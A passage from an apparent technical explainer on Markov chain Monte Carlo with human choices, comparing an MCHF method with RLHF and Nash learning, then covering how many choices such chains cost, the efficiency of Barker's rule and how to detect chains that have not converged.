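| MCHF in the long run | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Nash equilibrium with the same U and penalty | 40% | 23% | 37% |

The first step comes close to RLHF because it compares each answer with the reference model's typical answers. The second step compares answers with those that are now common. A has become common and C usually beats it, so C gains. Koriyama and Liang prove that this pattern holds in general when d is small. In that case, MCHF and Nash learning make the same main correction to RLHF, and two steps capture it. Here d is 0.73, which isn't small, but the results are still similar.

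MCHF can also refine an answer while someone is using it. In Koriyama and Liang's example, three people have the rankings 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2. The Nash equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, so the first person needs three draws on average to see answer 3, their favorite. A chain that always moves to the answer most people prefer to the current one takes two draws on average. But showing the three answers in random order without repeats would also take two, so the example is weak evidence for the method.

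Apart from a simulation with 20 options, the case for MCHF is entirely mathematical, and Koriyama and Liang leave building it for language models to future work. One obstacle is drawing from P(x,y), which covers every possible answer. A program could approximate it by drawing 16 answers from the reference model, comparing each with the current one and picking among them in proportion to e^U. Computing U requires a choice probability, which a single rater's choice doesn't provide, so a preference model would have to supply it. The theory also assumes that U is bounded, but log odds are infinite for unanimous choices. Developers also often use a β much smaller than 1. Dividing U by β = 0.1 makes d ten times as large, and for the running data this raises the number of steps guaranteed to halve the distance from less than one to about 32.

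### What a run costs

Chains with people take hundreds of choices even for simple categories.

| What people judged | Choices per person and category | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a fish | 240 | 33–45% |
| Stick-figure animals with nine features | 999 | 14–31% |
| Fruit with six features of shape and color | 2,001 | 2.5–15% |

Researchers can split a chain between several people. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, looked for happy and sad faces among 1,271 photographs. The program could not adjust the features of a photograph, so it linked each one to a fixed number of similar photographs and proposed only those, which keeps the proposals symmetric. Each person made 100 choices for each of four chains, plus practice and attention checks, in about 25 minutes. The next person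 continued each chain where the last had stopped. Ten people produced four chains of 1,000 choices each, whereas comparing every pair of photographs once would have taken 807,085 choices.

Successive samples resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples. In the example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a chain of 1,000 choices estimates A's share about as precisely as 450 independent draws, with a typical error of 2.3 percentage points. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to 1,000 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs gives a typical error of 2.2 points. Sampling therefore has no advantage with a few options, but it is useful when good options are rare among a huge number of poor ones.

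Barker's rule is also somewhat inefficient because it often rejects a better proposal. *Exact MCMC for Intractable Proposals* (2024) reports that the Metropolis rule is about 1.39 times as efficient when both rules use their best proposal widths, but the Metropolis rule would require people never to reject a better option. At its best width, Barker's rule accepts about 25 percent of proposals with one feature and 16 percent with many. Sanborn and colleagues aimed for 20 to 40 percent, so they might have needed fewer choices with somewhat wider proposals.

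### Detecting a chain that has not converged

As in Bayesian fitting, researchers discard the burn-in, the early part of a chain. No test proves that the rest of the chain has converged, but several can reveal a problem. The simplest is to start a few chains far apart and see whether they meet. For a single feature such as height, Sanborn and Griffiths required every chain to cross another, a condition they call necessary but not sufficient for convergence. With more features, researchers can plot the chains and discard early samples until the chains look alike.

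Chains get stuck most easily when good options form separate groups. Suppose red and green apples each have a strength of 100, and brown apples, which lie between them in color, have a strength of 1. If the program proposes only neighboring colors, a chain that starts at red takes about 400 steps on average to reach green, and looks stable until then. If one proposal in ten is a color drawn at random, the average falls to about 50 steps.

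Sanborn and colleagues had this problem in their fruit experiment, even though a fifth of their proposals made large jumps in shape or color. People rejected at least 85 percent of proposals, and the three chains for each fruit did not all visit the same clusters. Simulations showed that three chains that had not converged could produce a similar number of clusters from a category with only one, so the clusters may not mean that people think of apples as several distinct kinds.

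Even when chains agree, they may not be sampling from a fixed distribution. In a pilot study in which people learned about the fish only at the beginning, one person's chains met and then drifted up and down together, probably because the person's idea of a farmed fish was changing during the test. Sanborn and colleagues then mixed training trials in with the choices and no longer saw the drift.
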